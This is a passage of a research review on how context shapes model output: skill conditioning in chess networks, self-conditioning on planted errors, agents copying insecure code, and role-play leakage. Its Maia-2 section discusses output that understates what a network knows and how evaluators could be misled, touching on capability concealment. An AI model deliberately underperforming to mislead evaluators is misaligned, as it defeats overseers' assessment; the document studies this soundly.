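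On a normal board, the vector added less than three points to the larger network's score. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training data, 1690, is higher than the network's own level of play. The network would then already be predicting the moves of players who are too strong for it to imitate, so raising its estimate of their skill would do little to improve its play.

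Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the skill vector. The closest later work, *Playing Dumb* (2026), examines the representations inside Maia-2, a network that receives the players' ratings as an input and so doesn't have to infer them.

### Running totals with planted mistakes

In some research on language models, the record consists of the model's own replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025, revised 2026), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the word is "fault", worth −19, the right reply is 38.

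A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so a turn that starts from a wrong total can still be correct. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

The growing length of the input alone could explain this decline. To separate length from content, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong replies in the history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. As the fraction of wrong replies rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in models of every size, an effect they call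 self-conditioning. Larger models handled long inputs better, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning and may have been more prone to it.

Reasoning before each reply removed the effect in Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and prompts to check earlier totals gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns helped a Gemma 3 model, although that also shortens the input.

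Sinha and colleagues offer two reasons why thinking helps. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim more for success on the task than for a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that works only from the user's words ignores the planted mistakes, so they would not affect it, however they normally cause further errors. The benefit of thinking is therefore little evidence about what causes self-conditioning.

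Thinking does not always fix this problem either. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models a failed attempt at the problem they had to solve and told them to verify it first. On a set of ten competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. Most other open models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points on the same problems, while GPT-5 lost less than one and Gemini 3 Pro none. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. However, unlike Sinha and colleagues' planted totals, the failed attempt was at the same problem the models had to solve, so it gave them wrong reasoning to follow.

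### A careless author or a copied pattern

Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to the way models' personalities shift over long conversations, and describe the drift as "toward a personality that makes errors". On this reading, the model, like the chess network after a random opening, estimates the competence of whoever produced the totals and answers as that person would.

Two simpler explanations fit the results as well as the idea that the model represents the author as careless. The model might be copying a pattern, continuing a list in which totals often fail to match the words. Or the wrong totals might make it less certain what the task is, since replies that break a rule are evidence against that rule. The researchers did not probe for a representation of the author or of competence, so their results don't favour the careless-author explanation over the other two.

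A separate doubt is that the planted totals may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself. This difference can matter. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors in chains of reasoning. The skill transferred poorly to the models' own errors, and even a model that had noticed its mistake often repeated it. Sinha and colleagues' result establishes that a flawed history in the model's turns lowers its accuracy, but the model's real mistakes could have a larger or smaller effect.

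There is good evidence that models copy their earlier answers when asked the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models multiple-choice science questions with four options. They picked one of the three wrong options at random, presented it as the model's answer in several earlier turns, and asked the question again. If this only made the model more careless, about a third of its wrong answers should match the planted one, since it was chosen at random from three. The table gives the range across the seven models.

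| Earlier turns with the planted answer | Share of wrong answers that repeated it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45–87% |
| 5 | 65–94% |
| 10 | 75–99% |

Models can also copy the structure of a failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, so they measured similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. After reading a failed attempt, the models produced solutions that were closer to it than the ones they produced from scratch. Inferring low skill from the failure would explain worse solutions, but not their resemblance to that particular failure.

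These results don't transfer directly to the running sum, where each turn brings a new word and repeating an old answer doesn't help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a task closer to the running sum. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a long series of records and had to number each one. About a hundred steps in, Serval added ten to the number in the model's latest reply. In all 20 runs the numbering was still exactly ten too high some 16 to 20 steps later. When a line before each message stated the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

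The model in Serval's test kept adding one to the wrong value, so it made no further mistakes by Sinha and colleagues' measure. But one slip in a hundred steps is only weak evidence of carelessness, and adding one is so easy that even a careless author would usually get it right. Serval's data also suggest that some late errors have a cause other than earlier mistakes. The model became worse at spotting repeated records late in the run even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake in the history, although this rests on five late errors on each of two machines.

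*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism for copying. In its experiments, a "yes" or "no" planted in the model's own previous turn shifted the model's reply to a second, different question. In base models, ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect, but in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the ten highest-scoring heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. A few heads that bring earlier answers forward would be enough for simple copying, but the larger models evidently use a more distributed mechanism.

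The evidence from agents, models that act over many steps in some environment, is mixed. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for signs that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. They inserted failed actions and error messages into an agent's history without changing the household. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length did.

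The extra drop in performance did not clearly grow with the number of failures. One inserted failure lowered performance by 3.8 or 2.0 points more than neutral text did, depending on when it came, and three lowered it by 2.6 or 2.9 points more. A worsening estimate of the agent's competence should have made the drop larger after three failures than after one, but differences this small could be noise.

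Removing a mistake from the record can even do harm. Earlier work on self-conditioning used planted histories, with no environment for the mistakes to affect, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a planning task, then had a different model take over. In some runs they rewrote the record to show the right value but left the wrong one in the system. The new model then got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the record was left alone.

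As Pakhomov and colleagues note, a model that copies from the record should do better here, because the correct value is now there to copy. A model that estimates skill from the record would seemingly do better too, because the record contains one fewer mistake. One explanation they leave open is that the new model used the record to work out what remained to be done, and skipped an entry that appeared to be finished.

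If models estimate an author's competence, the effect of a mistake should depend on who appears to have made it. In Nam and colleagues' tests of three larger models, a wrong solution to a programming problem lowered accuracy by 45% when it appeared as the user's suggestion and by 36% when it appeared as the model's own earlier answer. On controversial claims, the pattern was reversed, with the models switching sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% when it came from the user. The comparison is rough because the planted answer could appear several times in the model's turns but only once in the user's.

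*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) varied the apparent source more directly, placing identical errors in the model's own output and in outside text. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. If the blind spot arose because the model had inferred that the author was incompetent, one word should do little to reduce it, although "Wait" might also mark the author as someone who checks their work. *Self-Correction Bench* connects the failure to training text that rarely shows anyone correcting a mistake midway.

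A single error often doesn't stop a model from reaching the right answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a model's correct reasoning and had it continue from there. The change led to the wrong answer in 28% or 43% of cases, depending on how they classified the results. In the rest, the model corrected the error or reached the right answer as if the altered step weren't there.

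An experiment to separate an estimate of competence from copying would have to test the model on a task other than the one with the mistakes. For example, the record could show two bookkeepers, Ann and Ben, who take alternate turns and keep separate totals. Half of Ann's totals are wrong and all of Ben's are right. The model would then supply each bookkeeper's next total and their answer to a different kind of problem, such as putting five words in alphabetical order. The researchers would swap the names in half the runs.

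If the model copies without regard to names, Ann's and Ben's next totals should be equally unreliable. If it associates wrong totals with Ann's name, or has become uncertain about the rule for her totals, only her totals should be less reliable. If it estimates Ann's competence, her word lists should also be worse than Ben's.

Researchers could look for the model's estimate of skill by training a probe on unrelated work by skilled and unskilled people, then testing whether the probe distinguishes Ann's turns from Ben's. If it does, steering the model along the probe's direction should improve both Ann's totals and her word lists, and by more than steering equally far in a random direction. Researchers could also test whether the model's own mistakes affect the estimate in the same way by replacing Ann with the model and comparing mistakes it actually made with planted ones of the same kind.

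### Flawed code as context

Programmers also differ in skill, and language models write worse code after bad code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, reports that Codex produced more bugs when the prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained good code, even with an instruction to write correct code. The researchers concluded that Codex was capable of better code than it wrote.

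They also considered whether strange input had merely confused the model, but thought this unlikely because they had chosen bugs that are common in public code, such as counting one item too many or mistyping a character. The objection applies more strongly to Karvonen's random chess openings, since the training games contain almost nothing like them.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that in the Codex results, larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on clean and buggy prompts widened. Buggy code probably precedes more buggy code in the training data, so a better predictor should reproduce that connection more faithfully. This would also fit the running-sum task, where scale didn't reduce the problem. The trend doesn't show what the larger models have learned, because scale could improve both how well they estimate an author's skill and how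 well they copy patterns.

Other results from that period are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed a single operator in unfinished programs, and the share of completed programs that passed their tests fell by more than half for one model. But the altered line stays in the program, so the model has to work around it, which is difficult however skilled the author seems. Some code is also easy to get wrong. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that on bug-prone code, models were about as likely to produce a buggy completion as a correct one.

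Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, avoided the first problem by changing only code elsewhere in the project. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, an agent had to fill in missing code, while similar code elsewhere either included or lacked a security check. All five models tested wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. The five models also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the effect persists in very capable models.

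Another comparison resembles the transfer test with the two bookkeepers. The agents wrote a new web application in a project that already contained several unrelated ones. When the existing applications had security flaws that could also occur in the new one, the share of correct and secure results was on average 3.4 points lower than in an empty project. When the existing flaws could not occur in the new application, the share changed little. This favours the explanation that agents use existing code as a template, because an agent that had judged its predecessors careless should have become less careful in both cases. The contrast is modest, however, because even the relevant flaws lowered the share by only 3.4 points.

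Sun and colleagues also questioned the agents about insecure code the agents had written for the C and C++ projects. When asked to explain the insecure choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. This agrees with the template explanation, but an explanation given afterwards need not describe what caused the choice. When asked instead to review the code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. In most cases, then, they had reproduced a flaw they were able to recognise.

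## Playing at a given skill level without losing knowledge

Chess is a cleaner setting than code for studying how a model's output can understate its ability, because some chess networks take a skill level as an input. Researchers can keep the position and the weights fixed, change only the skill level, and examine what changes inside the network.

### Maia-2 and its two ratings

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia, reports that the natural ways of weakening a chess engine do not make it play like humans at any particular level. Maia instead used nine networks trained on human games, each for a different skill level, but they were inconsistent with one another. One network might find the best move in a position where the network for the next level up blundered.

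*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games. Its inputs are the current position and the rating categories of the player about to move and the opponent. There are 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The network outputs a probability for each move the human might play. It predicts the actual move 53.3% of the time, against 51.4% for the best of the original networks. Its probability for the best move rises steadily with the rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original networks.

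The user gives Maia-2 both players' ratings, much as an operator gives a Decision Transformer the requested return. Maia-2 doesn't receive the earlier moves, so it cannot infer skill from them as Karvonen's networks seem to. It distinguishes between the two ratings. Changing the rating of the player to move changes the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating does so at most 6% of the time.

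The ratings enter late in the computation. Twelve convolutional blocks, which look for patterns across neighbouring squares, first turn the position into eight maps of the board. Each map becomes a token, and the tokens pass through two transformer blocks. There, each token forms a query that determines how much information it takes from each of the others. Maia-2 adds the ratings to these queries:

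query = (part computed from the position) + W × (mover's rating, opponent's rating)

Each rating here is a learned list of 128 numbers, and W is a learned matrix. The network then averages the tokens into 1,024 numbers, and a final linear layer, which is the same for every rating, converts these into scores for the possible moves.

### Knowledge encoded and knowledge used

When a network predicts a novice's blunder, its activations at a low rating might contain less information about the threat that the novice overlooks, or they might contain just as much but give it less influence on the move. Some older simulated students worked in the first way. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes rule-based programs that modelled errors as systematic bugs in a procedure, and such programs need not contain the correct procedure.

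*Playing Dumb* tests which explanation fits Maia-2. The researchers gave both players the same rating and searched for positions where the network predicts a poor move at low ratings, then the best move from some higher rating onward. They kept the 1,147,280 positions in which the move predicted at the lowest rating reduces the winning probability by more than ten percentage points.

They then defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern whether a particular square holds a piece with more attackers than defenders. The others include pins, danger to the king, and forks, in which one piece attacks two others. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated prediction deals with at least one concept that the low-rated prediction fails to deal with, so the concepts are relevant to the blunders.

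For each concept and rating category, the researchers trained a linear probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

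The researchers then tested whether the activations at low ratings could support better moves. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a separate copy of the output layer, with the rest of the network frozen, to predict the best move at every rating. Maia-2 already predicts this move at its highest rating.

In another test, they left the weights unchanged and steered the network by amplifying internal features associated with the relevant concept. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For comparison, they amplified randomly chosen features in the same way. The table shows how often Maia-2 predicted the best move in positions held back from training.

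| Rating | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The lowest band starts above zero because it includes the 1100 to 1199 rating category, where Maia-2 has already switched to the best move in some positions. Output layers retrained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in this band, so most of the improvement did not depend on training with low-rated activations. *Playing Dumb* concludes that Maia-2 retains the measured knowledge at low ratings but uses it differently.

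### Testing that conclusion

Some of the stability in the probes may come from the architecture. Each transformer block adds its results to the tokens it receives and does not replace them, so

activations after a block = activations before the ratings enter + updates that depend on the ratings

The first term is identical at every rating. Tang and colleagues, who ran their own probes on Maia-2, point out that probe results from before the ratings enter the model cannot vary with rating. It is unclear how much this term contributes to the 96%, because the probes in *Playing Dumb* read the average of the eight tokens, and averaging discards some of the information in the individual tokens. Running the same probes on the average just before the first transformer block would help settle this. So would a comparison with a random-weight model, like Karvonen's, since some of the concepts, such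 as having two bishops, are very simple properties of the board.

The result also depends on which concept is probed. Tang and colleagues found no effect of rating on probes for concepts close to the rules, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. But when they probed for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, accuracy after the ratings had entered was higher for higher-rated players, and lower than it had been before the ratings entered. At low ratings, information about who stands better becomes harder to read from the activations, as the first explanation predicts.

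None of the 172 concepts requires looking ahead. A novice can see that a queen is free to take and still miss that taking it allows checkmate two moves later. If low ratings made Maia-2 look ahead less, the probes could still give the same results. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest extending the method to plans that span several moves.

The retrained layers compensate for Maia-2's skill adjustment by recovering good moves from the low-rated activations, but this result does not show where or how the adjustment happens. The output layer receives no separate rating, so if the unmodified network predicts different moves for the same board at different ratings, the activations reaching that layer must already differ. The adjustment must therefore happen in the transformer blocks.

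The layers also had help that Maia-2 doesn't get, because every training position for a given layer contained the same concept and the best move always dealt with it. A layer trained on threatened pieces on e5 could learn to move or defend whatever is on e5. When the researchers tested the layers on other concepts, they did worse on average than the unmodified network in every band but the lowest. The researchers take this as evidence that the layers recovered knowledge of particular concepts and had not just become stronger in general. But it also means that each layer learned which concept to respond to from the choice of training positions. A single layer retrained on all 71 concepts at once would be a stricter test.

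Steering has a similar limitation, since the researchers chose which concept to amplify. It is still good evidence that the concept features can affect the move, because the researchers did not retrain Maia-2 and the random features had almost no effect.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a newer network that avoids the architectural problem. Maia-3 represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and attaches both ratings to every token at the input, so no part of the network processes the board without the ratings. It also receives the seven previous positions, and its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 predicts 52.0%.

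In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of the 128 attention heads in an eight-layer version of Maia-3, one at a time, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, to find the typical depth of the heads that affect the move. For moves that fork the king and queen, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this depth by 0.88 of a layer for knights and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawns, bishops and rooks.

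For knight forks, one early head contributed about the same amount at every rating. As the rating rose, two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential, and at a rating of 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The depth for blunders also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers while their probability fell, so growing confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift.

This result shows that the rating changes which parts of the network matter for a move. It is compatible with *Playing Dumb*, since the deeper heads could be detecting forks at every rating but having less effect at low ones. They could also be doing less computation at low ratings. Litman's measure can't distinguish these possibilities because it records only a head's effect on the final score. Probing the two deeper heads for forks at ratings of 700 and 2500 would better distinguish them. Running all 172 concept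 probes on Maia-3 would show whether the stability holds when the ratings enter at the start.

The best-supported finding is therefore that when Maia-2 is given a low rating, its activations still contain enough information to choose much better moves than the ones it predicts. An evaluator who saw only the predicted moves would underestimate the network. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that language models work the same way, or that weak output reflects deliberate concealment.

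### Labelled experts and novices

Maia-2 always receives a rating, which labels the demonstrator's competence. *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data* (Yu, Kaushik and Thompson, 2026) compares networks trained with and without such labels. The demonstrators move from a start to a goal on a 20 × 20 grid, and entering some rectangular zones incurs a penalty. The expert takes the best route around these zones, while the novice ignores them and heads for the goal.

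In most of the training records, the novice sets out, and the expert takes over and finishes the route if the novice spends two consecutive steps in a high-penalty zone. In the rest, the expert acts alone. The researchers trained a separate small transformer for each grid, using 100,000 records per network. The networks received no map, so they had to learn from the routes which zones to avoid.

In the labelled version, an "expert" token precedes each expert route. A "novice" token precedes each mixed route, and an "expert" token marks the point where the expert takes over. These labels are arbitrary to the network and could equally well have been "A" and "B". The test used new combinations of start and goal for which the novice would walk through a costly zone.

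When only 0.5% of the records showed the expert alone, unlabelled networks almost never produced the best route. Labelled networks did so about 30% of the time if the prompt included the "expert" token. The reason is easy to see in terms of probabilities. At the start of a route, an unlabelled network should predict

P(step) = 0.005 × P(step | expert) + 0.995 × P(step | novice)

The expert has little effect on this mixture. The token removes the second term, and the network then predicts what the expert would do, to the extent that it has learned this.

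Besides the 500 expert-only records, the network could also learn about the expert from the mixed records, where the "expert" token appeared whenever the expert took over. To measure the effect of these corrections, Yu and colleagues replaced the mixed records with routes by the novice alone. When expert-only records made up 5% of the data or less, networks trained on the mixed records did better than those trained on the replacements. The corrections only show the expert leaving costly zones, but they helped the networks avoid entering them. This suggests the networks learned something about the expert that carried over from one situation to another, although nobody probed their activations to find out what.

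Networks trained on labelled routes failed completely when the prompt left out the label, and Yu and colleagues conclude that they had come to rely on it. But every route in training began with a label, so a prompt without one was also unfamiliar, and the failure is weak evidence about what the networks had learned about the two demonstrators.

Hiding some of the labels at random during training solved this problem. The resulting networks kept their advantage when the prompt included the token. Without the token, they did about as well as networks trained without labels, finding the best route in proportion to the share of expert records, so they still did not act like experts by default.

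Something similar happens in language models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's web domain placed before the text. Models trained only on labelled documents got worse when the label was missing, so the method omits the labels for the last 10% of training.

### Another agent's level and the model's own

Maia-2 can predict a blunder even when its activations contain enough information to find the best move. A labelled navigation network can follow the novice's route, although the same weights can also produce the expert's. A model can therefore keep a demonstrator's skill separate from what it can compute itself, so an observer could mistake deliberately weak play for a sign of what the system is trying to achieve.

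Neither study shows that the model represents this as a difference between another agent and itself. Maia-2 takes a rating as input, and ratings of 1100 and 2000 both describe human players. It has no setting for its own strength. If it plays a whole game at 1100, its inputs are the same as if a person had made the earlier moves. Similarly, the navigation networks receive the same "expert" token before a recorded expert's steps in training and before their own steps in the test.

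The comparison is easier to study in language models that play a less knowledgeable character, because researchers can also question the model out of character. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes such as one where a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned the twin's fact.

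After this correction, 11 open-weight models used speech the character could not understand in 67% of replies and speech the character could not hear in 72%. Most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. In scenes where a model correctly answered a separate question about whether the character understood the speech, it still used speech the character could not understand in 68% of replies. These models had the information needed to separate the character's knowledge from their own but did not act on it. Maia-2 does the opposite, because the low rating determines its move even though better information is present.

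Most proprietary models kept to the character's limits. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used the forbidden content in at most 1% of replies. But changes in how the prompt presented the scene raised the rate from almost zero to 13% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 21% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that reliably represented and used the difference between its own knowledge and the character's should not be so sensitive to layout.

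Asking models to write the line as the scene's author, instead of speaking as the character, made little difference. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends simulating students in the third person. It argues that a model asked to act as a weak student has to suppress what it knows, whereas a model asked to predict a particular student's next answer can use the correct solution to work out where the student will go wrong.

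Their system summarises a student's record, predicts the student's likely error on the current problem, and turns this prediction into rules that the answer must follow. On a Brazilian science exam, real students averaged 39% and the system's simulated students 38%, while ordinary role-play scored about 82%. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, role-play instead scored too low, at about 50% against a real average of 83%. So role-play's results don't simply reflect the model's full ability.

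Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the explicit prediction of how the student will handle each problem. The change from first person to third probably didn't cause it, because one of the role-play methods received the same third-person summary of each student and still produced similar scores for nearly all of them. A direct test would give a model the same prediction in both conditions and vary only whether it answers as the student or about the student.

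*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also provides some evidence about what happens inside a language model that plays such a character. It tested models playing historical figures, using linear probes on their activations to measure how true various statements appeared, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama-3.3-70B adopted the figure's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. But scores for false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, rose by only 0.05.

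A more intensive form of character training moved them by 0.12. The model then defended these statements 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning. The way a model acquires a character therefore seems to affect how separate the character's beliefs stay from the model's own representation of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even if the probes do track truth, a low score for the aether statement shows that the model represents it as false, but doesn't show whether the model also represents that the character would disagree.

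## How models react to their own text

When a language model answers a question or plays a character, its own words soon become part of its input. Post-trained models predict the next word more confidently when the preceding words are their own. G. and Lindsey documented this effect in *From Simulation to Enaction*, where "simulation" means predicting text whoever wrote it, and "enaction" means producing text while recognising it as one's own output. The extra confidence is well supported, but much of it could come from familiarity alone.

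### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. If the model gives each possible word w a probability p(w), then

entropy H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

If only two words are possible and each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33 nats, and it is zero when the model is certain.

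Surprise, written S, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is also the training loss on that word. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, S is 0.11 if the likely word comes next and 2.30 if the other one does. The model's average surprise depends on how often each word comes next, and so on who picks the words.

| Who picks the word | How often they pick the likely one | Model's average surprise |
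|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 90% | 0.33 |
| An author with no preference | 50% | 1.20 |
| An author who always picks the likely word | 100% | 0.11 |

When a model samples text from its own probabilities, the text's average surprisal equals the model's entropy. Text by another author often has higher surprisal, though it can be lower if the text is very predictable.

### Five models read one another's answers

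G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee and what dark matter is. Each model then read all five sets of answers while the researchers recorded its entropy. Every model was least uncertain on its own answers.

This design rules out two simple explanations for why each model's entropy is lowest on its own answers. A model that was confident about everything would have low entropy on all five sets, not just its own, and an easily predicted set of answers would lower the entropy of all five models, not just the one that wrote it.

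The paper reports that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy, across model families and sizes. But when G. and Lindsey compared models by size, the gap was near zero at 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. For comparison, a model choosing between two words has an entropy of 0.1 nats if it gives one word a probability of 98%, and 0.4 nats if it gives one word a probability of 86%.

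The growth with size might mean that larger models are better at recognising their own text, or that post-training changes them more. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Instruction tuning lowered entropy on the models' own text and raised their loss on human text. Both changes were larger in the larger Qwen2.5 models, though the pattern did not hold in every model family.

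### Where the effect appears in training

The developers of OLMo-3 released versions of the model from successive stages of training, so G. and Lindsey could test when the effect appears.

| Stage | Text the model learns from | Lower entropy on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Text by others | Absent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers by others | Only in the Assistant's turn |
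| Preference training | Pairs of answers by others, one preferred | General |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | General, with a wider gap |

They also compared the base and post-trained versions of a Llama model, but the base model read the post-trained model's answers instead of its own. It may have shown no effect only because another model wrote the text. The OLMo-3 result is better evidence that post-training causes the effect.

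Surprisingly, the effect appears before OLMo-3 has learned from any of its own output. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. OLMo-3 wrote neither, so these pairs could not have directly taught it to tell its own text from other text.

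The contrast within each pair seems to matter more than the preferred answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes how the reasoning version got worse when trained on the preferred answers alone, but improved when trained to favour them over the rejected ones. Preference training pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart and does not reward a model for matching how often people use each word. G. and Lindsey suggest that this may be how the effect spreads beyond the Assistant's turn.

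They also suggest that the effect could reinforce itself. Post-training makes the model more confident about text in the Assistant's style, so its own answers contain fewer surprising words, which could make it more confident still. They say that they do not have a complete account.

### Base models on their own text

Base models also react to their own text, but they sometimes become less certain. Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written article, story or program and let them continue. The models' entropy rose as they wrote, to well above their loss on the human continuation. Larger models did better on code, but little better on articles and stories.

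Cao and colleagues explain the rise as an accumulation of errors. Sooner or later a model samples a word it has hardly seen in training, which causes more errors in the text that follows. A base model's own text can thus become distinguishable from human text, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in post-trained models.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found instead, in *LLM Probability Concentration*, that entropy usually falls as a model writes, in both base and post-trained models. Different sampling is a likely reason for the conflicting results. Their models chose only from the most probable words that together made up 90% of the probability, which excludes most of the rare words that cause derailment.

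They report uncertainty as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which can be read as the number of plausible next words. At the start of a reply, post-training could reduce the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in average entropy from 2.5 nats to 0.2. The effect of each main training stage varied by model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

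### How surprise changes entropy

G. and Lindsey traced part of the own-text effect to the model's reaction to surprising words. They took a fixed context, recorded the model's entropy H, added one word and recorded the new entropy H′. By repeating this with 20 words, from the most probable to much less likely ones, they could measure the effect of surprise while keeping the rest of the text the same. The results fitted an approximately straight line:

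(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The term (S − H) / H is the relative excess surprise, or how far the word's surprise exceeded its expected value under the model's predictions, as a fraction of that value. The slope a measures how sensitive the model's entropy is to this excess, and the intercept β is the change in entropy after a word exactly as surprising as expected.

The slope was similar for the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B, whether entering a chat reply or reading web text, and for the base model reading web text. The reaction to surprise therefore exists before post-training.

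The OLMo-3 result may therefore have a simple explanation. A model's excess surprise on its own samples averages zero, because entropy is defined as their average surprise. A good base model's excess surprise on human text also averages close to zero, because training matches its probabilities to how often people use each word. So the first term should not raise entropy on either kind of text, and there should be no gap.

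Post-training breaks this balance. In the two-word example, suppose an author uses both words equally often and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model's entropy and its average surprise on the author's text are both 0.69. If post-training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, entropy drops to 0.33 but average surprise on the author's text rises to 1.20. This excess surprise then raises the model's entropy on the author's later words, while on the model's own text surprise still equals entropy on average. Cao and colleagues' comparison shows both changes, lower entropy on the model's own text and higher loss on human text. A gap between the two kinds of text could arise this way even if the network does not represent who wrote them.

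The intercept needs a separate explanation. It was close to zero for web text in both models but strongly negative in the chat condition. Suppose the slope a is 0.2, the intercept β is −0.3, and entropy starts at 1. After a word that is exactly as surprising as expected, with a surprise of 1, entropy falls to 0.7. Entropy stays at 1 only if the word's surprise is 2.5. With the same slope and an intercept of zero, the first word would leave entropy at 1 and the second would raise it to 1.3.

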